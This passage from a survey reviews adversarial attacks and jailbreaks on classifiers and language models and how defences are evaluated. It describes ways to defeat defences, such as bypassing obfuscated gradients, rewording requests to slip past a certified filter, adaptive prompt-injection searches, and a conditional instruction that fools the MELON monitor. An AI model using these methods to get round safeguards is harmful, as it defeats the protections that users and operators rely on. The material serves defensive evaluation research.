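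Researchers have begun to study these cases by looking inside models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares harmful requests that a model refused with versions reworded to look harmless. When the model still refused the reworded version, the activity of its refusal features had hardly changed. This suggests that a rewording has to change their activity to succeed. The researchers compared requests whose outcomes they already knew, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the change in activity caused the jailbreak.

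Shallow alignment explains some plain-language jailbreaks, such as asking the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, but not many others. DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer, should remove much of this weakness, but Li and colleagues' red-teamers broke it more often than they broke two other defences for the same model. A skilled person can apparently steer a conversation so that nothing in it triggers a refusal.

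### Can one explanation cover all three?

The refusal direction comes closest, because researchers have connected it, or features like it, with suffixes, transfer and reworded requests. Interventions on language models also provide strong evidence for it. But it describes the last step of a jailbreak, when the model fails to refuse, and doesn't explain how the input caused that failure. A suffix might cause it by combining many small overlaps, and a pretext by making the request seem legitimate.

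| Explanation | Where researchers changed the supposed cause | What it explains best about jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Image classifiers of different designs | Attacks on images and embeddings |
| Geometry | Artificial spheres, with a proof | Failures that random tests miss |
| Non-robust features | Training data for image classifiers | Transfer |
| Superposition | Toy models | Unreadable suffixes and transfer |
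| Refusal direction | Chat models | How different attacks end in compliance |
| Shallow alignment | Chat models, with a partial effect | Agreeable openings and prefill attacks |

The first four explanations address how an unusual input causes a large internal effect, while the last two address refusal, which image classifiers never had. Superposition could connect the two groups. If the refusal direction overlaps with the directions for many unrelated concepts, a suffix that activates enough of those concepts could suppress refusal even if no single token is obviously related to it.

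Researchers could test the superposition explanation by identifying the concepts that a successful suffix activates, calculating their combined effect on the refusal direction, and removing them one group at a time. If refusals returned as predicted, that would be causal evidence for superposition in a language model. It would explain how an unreadable suffix works, but a persuasive story might succeed for a different reason.

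## Adaptive attacks as the test of a defence

A defence can stop every known attack and still fail against a new one designed to defeat it. Computer security has a rule for this problem that dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an article on military cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. An army can replace a leaked key much more easily than a whole system.

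In machine learning, the rule means that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows its design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker may respond with a new attack. In the paper's tests, the attacker knew the model's weights and the defence, but not the random numbers that some defences draw for each input, which are the nearest equivalent to a key.

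### Ten detectors

By 2017, attempts to make networks classify altered pictures correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect such pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who knew different amounts about the defence. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them but used a stronger attack than the designers had used. Against an attacker with full access, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

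One detector was a second network trained to distinguish natural pictures from altered ones. On MNIST, it classified 98% of pictures correctly when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven classes, ten for the digits and one for "adversarial", which was the output whenever the detector flagged a picture. An attack aiming for a particular digit therefore also had to evade the detector. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the changes rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

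Another detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejected pictures on which the runs disagreed. The same approach failed here, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, whose values varied too widely for gradient descent to work well. They replaced it with an average over several fixed versions of the randomised network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the pictures had to be about five times larger on CIFAR-10 but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner would have reported a working defence if they had stopped after their first attempt.

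### Obfuscated gradients

A year later, Athalye and colleagues found a common fault in defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined nine that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect that the researchers called obfuscated gradients. It took several forms, each with its own remedy:

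- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence rounds its input or processes it in abrupt steps. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole loop.

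With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that the designers had chosen. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Restoring the picture with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
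| Cleaning the picture by rebuilding or compressing it | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 32.8% | 0% |

The designers of the last defence had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and their claims held up. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% under a smaller limit on perturbation size.

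### How thermometer encoding misled its designers

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the kth digit is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.62 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

Suppose the attacker may change each value by up to 0.031. Lowering 0.62 to 0.589 changes the code to 1111100000, which may be enough to change the classifier's answer. But a very small change to 0.62 leaves the code as it was, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore gets no direction in which to move the value, even though a harmful change is within the limit.

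Athalye and colleagues got around this as follows:

1. Run the picture through the real encoding and the network, and compute the loss.
2. When computing the gradient, pretend that each digit rises steadily once the value passes its threshold, with a slope of 1.
3. Move the values in the direction that this substitute gradient indicates, and repeat.

If the loss falls by 2 when the sixth digit rises by 1, and the other digits have no effect, the true gradient is −2 × 0 = 0. The substitute gradient is −2 × 1 = −2, so the attacker lowers the value. Once it drops below 0.6, the sixth digit switches off and the loss rises. The approximation is crude, but the attack can work if it gives the right direction often enough.

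The designers built an adaptive attack for encoded pictures and trained the network against it, but the attack was weak. Under the stronger attack, the network's accuracy was 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' training achieved without any encoding.

The designers' own results contained a clue. Pictures built to attack a different network reduced the accuracy of the trained one to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can always submit the pictures built on the other network, so full access should never make an attack less effective. Such a result is a hardness inversion, in which an attacker does better at a task that ought to be harder. It usually means that the supposedly stronger attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

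- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- Random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit fails on some pictures.

### A checklist and thirteen more failures

In their 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. They warned that its items were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that following them without thought could do more harm than good. They also explained that outsiders checked so few defences because rebuilding them took so long. For the ICLR study, Athalye and his co-authors had spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them.

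A defence's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers combine the results of different attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half the pictures, but on different halves. Averaging the two results gives an accuracy of 50%, yet an attacker who tries both succeeds on every picture. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommended scoring each picture by the best attack against it.

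By 2020, designers routinely tried to attack their own defences, but their attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers of those defences had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A person has to work out what to search for, even if a program does the searching.

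The designers' common error was to treat a failure to find an attack as evidence that none existed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the resulting cycle of new defences and attacks persists, and finds no defence that is scalable, provably secure and robust in practice against the attacks that matter for today's image-reading models.

### The first defences for language models

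In 2023, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that research on language models was about to repeat this history. Defences had begun to appear soon after GCG, and Neel Jain and others had tested a set of simple ones, including filters and extra training, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. According to Schwinn and colleagues, the results suggested that filters might work better for text than they had for images. But Boreiko and colleagues later adapted PRS and GCG to a filter for unusual text, and both attacks got past it.

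To illustrate their warning, Schwinn and colleagues picked a certified defence published a month after GCG. It used a language model to check every substring of each input for harmful content. If an attacker appended a suffix to a harmful request, the original request would always be among the substrings, so the defence was at least as reliable as the model that checked them.

The guarantee assumed that the attacker needed to write a harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues first tried leaving the request out, but this made the search too difficult. They then replaced the incriminating words with vague ones and used GCG to find a suffix that made the model begin a harmful answer. The checking model flagged neither the request nor the suffix. The attack took them much less than a day, though they presented it as an illustration, not a full evaluation. The proof was still correct, but it only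 covered attackers who stated the harmful request explicitly.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, a 2024 paper by Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion, centres on adapting attacks to the target model. It uses the PRS attack that Boreiko and colleagues later tested. The attacker writes a prompt template, adjusts it to the target model if necessary, and adds a suffix. A program then changes the suffix at random and keeps each change that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. The attack requires the model's next-token probabilities but not its gradients.

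The gradient-free attack PRS beat the gradient-based attack GCG in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison. For an image classifier, this result would suggest that a defence had obfuscated the gradient. With text, it can happen even when no one has tried to obfuscate the gradient, because tokens cannot change in small steps.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, the most thorough test of language-model defences so far. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They complained that most designers tested their defences either on a fixed list of old attacks or with a general method, such as GCG, that they had not adapted. They thought this testing was worse than it had been in image research a decade earlier.

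Their attacks all repeat the same loop: propose some inputs, score the results, select the best and update the method. They used four versions:

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they found unreliable and used on only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks. In each session, the model had five tries and saw the defended system's response and a score after each one.
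- The search attack kept a varied pool of promising inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- For the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attacks seemed most likely to work on each defence. They tested jailbreak defences on HarmBench and most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar, and an attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. These are the best automated results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model for the first two defences and the four filters:

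| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can ignore instructions inside it | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
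| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters the input | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the input | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters the input | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | over 80% |

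(The figure for Data Sentinel is the accuracy with which the hijacked model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.)

Most designers had reported attack success rates near zero, with 2% for MetaSecAlign. The training-based defences failed because training on a fixed set of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones, a problem already familiar from image research. PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

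Knowing how the MELON defence works makes it easier to beat. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the tools' output. The defence relies on the assumption that if the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action came from the output. Without a description of MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its inputs happened to work only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description, it quickly found a conditional instruction that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

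AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A designer who added a worthless filter to GPT-5 Mini could therefore have tested it on the fixed attack and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

The headline figures also depend on the protected model. With the various defences added to GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, well below most of the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe that the attack would break GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

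### People against automated search

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search attack.

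The contest's figures also show that a simple success rate can be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard probably did not make the model weaker. The success rate depends on the participants as much as on the defence, because they differed in skill and effort, and many submissions came from beginners or from people repeating themselves.

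Scores can also be misleading when attacks are automated. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing language-model defences now resembles computer security more than research on adversarial examples. Computer security experts use automated tools, but they usually find the best attacks through their own ingenuity and tailor them to one system. Image research was unusual because an algorithm that needs little compute, such as projected gradient descent, could break most defences better than any person could. Attacks on language models have no algorithm as reliable and no definition of success as clear. The paper therefore urges designers to spend time trying to break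 their own defences by hand, and to publish those defences in a form that other people can easily try.

The contrast with image research is only partial, because people also had to tailor their attacks to image defences, as Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020. They did so by choosing a loss function and let a program produce the image, whereas a person attacking a language model can write the input directly. The attacker's main tool changed, although the rule about what the attacker knows stayed the same.

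### Casual attackers and layered defences

A defence that fails against experts may still stop everyone else. Nasr and colleagues call filters useful but limited, and accept that they can block unsophisticated attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues found mostly simple methods in real attacks, so this benefit could be considerable. A test on fixed attacks is a reasonable measure of it if the designers claim only to stop people who copy known attacks.

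Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence on its own, whereas companies often combine several, but they did report results for some pairs. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, 82% when Model Armor was added and 64% when PIGuard was added. The second defence helped but did not make the system secure, and PIGuard again roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed.

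They left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions cannot change such a plan and most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. Such defences suit only some tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) examine a wider group, in which a program outside the model decides which actions to permit. They warn that designers have mostly tested these on fixed attacks too. In their own test, one such defence, Progent, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small result, since they used a weak model and one handwritten attack template.

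*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from the protected models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This success may not extend to jailbreaks, because checking an answer for a known secret is much easier than recognising harmful advice.

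### How much effort should the attacker get?

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that capping the attacker's computation is meaningless, since a defence does not become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Real attackers have limited resources, but the search attack rarely needed many queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

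A fixed budget also allows fair comparison. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same limited attack, on the grounds that a ranking means nothing if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their own figures cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. But a fixed attack leaves out adaptation, which can greatly raise the success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. It measured the adaptive rates on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, which exaggerates the difference.

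A test can also report results at more than one budget. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, did this at Google DeepMind after older tests had stopped finding much. Fixed attacks had largely failed on leading models since mid-2025, and attacks from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their new attack used 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The agents tried to make a model perform an irrelevant but harmless action in 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon running the agents, these were the success rates:

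| Model under attack | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The researchers had switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, and a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a dangerous one. The figures therefore do not measure how often an attacker would succeed against Google's products. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with the filters on, a version of the attack run by GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

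The strength of the attacking model mattered as much as the number of queries. When Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded within 150 queries in the main comparison, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of the scenarios. Designers who test a defence against today's best attacker may therefore have to test it again when a stronger model comes out, even if the defence hasn't changed.

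## Robustness leaderboards and jailbreak benchmarks

Few researchers have time to design an adaptive attack for every new defence. By the early 2020s there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) partly addressed this problem with a public leaderboard that tests every image classifier the same way.

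The leaderboard fixes one limit for each norm and dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 (the L∞ limit), or change the whole picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. On ImageNet the L∞ limit is 4/255. A model's score is its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly under attack. A program can check each altered picture by comparing two labels, without human judgment. The score is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because attacks can't reliably find the worst perturbation and a better attack could lower the score.

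Designers submit their trained models, and the organisers run the test themselves. Anyone can download more than 80 of the models, so outsiders no longer have to rebuild a defence before testing it.

RobustBench also excludes defences that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop during classification. These restrictions rule out most of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found. Croce and colleagues admitted that this could bias the leaderboard, but they chose to test fewer defences so that the results would be reliable.

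### AutoAttack

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to run without any tuning. It consists of four attacks. RobustBench runs them in order, each only on the pictures that survived the ones before:

1. APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
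2. A second version of APGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. It also tries nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". The probability of "dog" is 0.87, and an attacker can follow the gradient. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answer for every picture, but the probability of "dog" rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein's loss, in its basic form, is

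DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it.

An ensemble needs only one of its attacks to work on each picture, so it can still find errors when another attack fails. On one CIFAR-10 defence from 2019, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the version with the new loss lowered it to 41.2%. On another model, FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, but Square Attack cut it to 20.4%.

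Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### How adaptive attacks correct the table

When a test is fixed, designers may build defences that happen to beat it. The leaderboard therefore has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and outsiders can submit results. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the attacks that do. This is a hardness inversion, one of the signs of a faulty test. The model on which FAB failed triggered this warning. Its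 designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack, but it scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times.

These are some entries for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, from a copy of the RobustBench table stored in April 2026:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Second place, MeanSparse (2024) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
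| First place in 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |

MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack results alone, but it fell to second place after an adaptive attack replaced part of its gradient with a smooth approximation. The table shows steady progress up to 2024 but lists no defence published since then, and the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images.

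*VanillaBench*, a study from July 2026, objects that RobustBench leaves out ordinary models and so hides how much a defence reduces accuracy. It finds that recent defences come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but that a substantial gap remains on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. The objection is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where RobustBench's table includes one ordinary network. The leading defence is only about one point less accurate than that network on unaltered pictures, although it is a larger network and its designers used 300 million additional synthetic images.

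### Three benchmarks for jailbreaks

By early 2024, papers on jailbreaks were testing attacks in inconsistent ways, a problem RobustBench had addressed for images. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different test procedures in earlier work. The number of tokens a model was allowed to write before a simple word-matching judge checked the text could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* set this number at 512.

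Two other benchmarks appeared within weeks, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). Patrick Chao had also led the work on PAIR. Five of the twelve people who created JailbreakBench had built RobustBench, and the JailbreakBench leaderboard reused RobustBench's code.

| | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
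|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 110 include an image | 313 | 100, with 100 harmless requests on the same topics |
| Judge | Llama 2 13B, retrained for the task | GPT-4o mini with a scoring guide, or a retrained Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| First large test | 18 attacks on 33 models and defences | 37 attacks on 3 models | 4 attacks on 4 models |

HarmBench has the widest range of requests of the three benchmarks, including 100 for copyrighted text, which a program can check by comparing the output with the original. Using it, Mazeika and colleagues found that no attack or defence worked well in every case, and that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. They also released a training method, R2D2. JailbreakBench stores each attack's prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts so that others can rerun them. StrongREJECT focuses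 on whether an answer would help the attacker.

### An attack that wins compliance and poor answers

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they read the full answers, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent, although the published example had seemed to show GPT-4 starting to give dangerous instructions.

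Their judge first decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and converts to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Two hypothetical attacks are each tried on 100 requests. Attack A gets 80 answers. Ten are excellent and score 1. The other 70 get the lowest rating for being specific, which converts to 0, and a 2 for being convincing, which converts to 0.25, so each scores the average, 0.125. Attack B gets only 40 answers, but each has ratings of 5 and 4, which convert to 1 and 0.75, for a score of 0.875.

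| | Judge that only looks for refusals | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | (10 × 1 + 70 × 0.125) / 100 = 0.19 |
| Attack B | 40% | (40 × 0.875) / 100 = 0.35 |

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared their ratings with those of several automated judges. A judge that searched for common refusal phrases rated answers too high by an average of 0.48 on a 0–1 scale. Its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the worse attacks first. StrongREJECT's scoring guide rated answers too high by an average of 0.01, and its ranking correlated at 0.85 with the human one.

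Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more compliant. They tested this on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of its answers could vary. The attacks that made ordinary models comply most tended to worsen Dolphin's answers and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Most of the 37 attacks scored far below what their designers had claimed. But the models were not safe, because an attacker who could pick the best attack for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three.

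### How well judges agree with people

The JailbreakBench team compared six judges on 200 attempted jailbreaks and 100 harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled every example and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The majority verdict served as the right answer:

| Judge | Agrees with the experts | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
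| Word matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

HarmBench's judge does poorly here, and many of its errors came from the 100 harmless exchanges. But it was nearly as good as StrongREJECT's in Souly and colleagues' comparison, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes its agreement with people as comparable to GPT-4's. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which answers it has to score, and a new attack may produce answers unlike those people used to check the judge.

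A judge's errors also add up when an attacker tries repeatedly. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and the errors are independent. An attack that makes up to 90 attempts and stops at the first apparent success would then appear to succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.98⁹⁰), even if the model never gave a harmful answer. This kind of error can't occur on RobustBench, where a program checks each attempt against a known label.

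### The missing AutoAttack

Chao and colleagues allowed several threat models because the field had not agreed on one. Attackers may use the model's weights, its token probabilities or only its answers, and their prompts can be any length. Attackers may not change the developer's instructions or write the start of the model's reply. The leaderboard labels each entry with the access it needed, but visitors still have to decide whether two entries are comparable.

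The lack of a standard attack is a bigger problem. These are the success rates of the first four attacks on JailbreakBench:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PRS | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Without PRS, Llama 2 would have looked almost invulnerable. Adding that one attack raised its worst result by 87 points. PRS relies on a hand-written template, and nobody knows how well the next template might work. AutoAttack can also miss errors, but corrections to its scores near the top of the table are usually a few points at most.

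Chao and colleagues left the choice of attack open because they expected each defence to need a different one. RobustBench could standardise its attack because it excluded defences that needed tailored attacks. A jailbreak benchmark with a similar rule would have to exclude most proposed defences, including many of the twelve that adaptive attacks broke in 2025.

Results on Llama 2 also show how hard it is to compare papers. The paper that introduced GCG reported a 56% success rate on the model with a separate suffix for each request, while JailbreakBench measured 3%. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's lower results mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

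### Models that change, and settings that nobody reports

Open models stay the same after release, so anyone can repeat a test on Llama 2 or Vicuna years later, but a company can change a commercial model at any time. The role-play template in the table failed on every request to the GPT models, and Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so popular. They chose an open model as their judge to avoid such changes. But open models become outdated, and a high score on a model from 2023 is weak evidence about current ones.

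Even a fixed model can give different results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in setup, all of which a careful researcher might have chosen:

| Chat format | Tokens the attack may use | Precision of the weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's default | Strict filter | 16 bits | 85% |
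| Meta's recommended | Filter from a common GCG program | 16 bits | 78% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict filter | 16 bits | 77% |
| Meta's recommended | Non-English characters allowed as well | 16 bits | 73% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict filter | 8 bits | 71% |
| No developer instructions | Strict filter | 16 bits | 47% |

On Llama 2, mishandling a single space at the start of the reply cut the attack success rate by 28%. Such mistakes produce no error message, so a researcher might never notice them.

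Small samples also add noise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%, and Beyer and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40 requests. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the interval extends only about one percentage point either side. Enlarging a test takes more computation with text than with images, because searches such as GCG are far more computationally intensive.

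Beyer and colleagues also scored more than five million answers with both HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's judges. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Because the gap varies between models, the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. The researchers recommend using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

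They also present the opposing case, that a small test is enough to detect a large effect, as with PRS on 50 requests, and that other fields have made progress with flawed measures. This is a fair argument for benchmarks as research tools, but it doesn't justify ranking two defences that differ by five points on 100 requests.

### Judge error in 2026

Later benchmarks have measured these errors more openly but have not removed them. In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Its group of automated judges missed 16.4% of the answers that broke the benchmark's rules and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those that did not. MLCommons says this level of error is well above its target, and that answers to jailbreaks are much harder for both models and people to assess than answers to plain requests.

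If those rates applied equally to every model, one that broke the rules 10% of the time would appear to do so in

0.10 × 83.6% + 0.90 × 37.9% = 42.5%

of cases. A model that broke the rules twice as often would score 47.0%. Doubling the real failure rate would raise the measured one by less than five points. An evaluator could correct for a known, constant error, but Beyer and colleagues' results suggest that the error varies from model to model.

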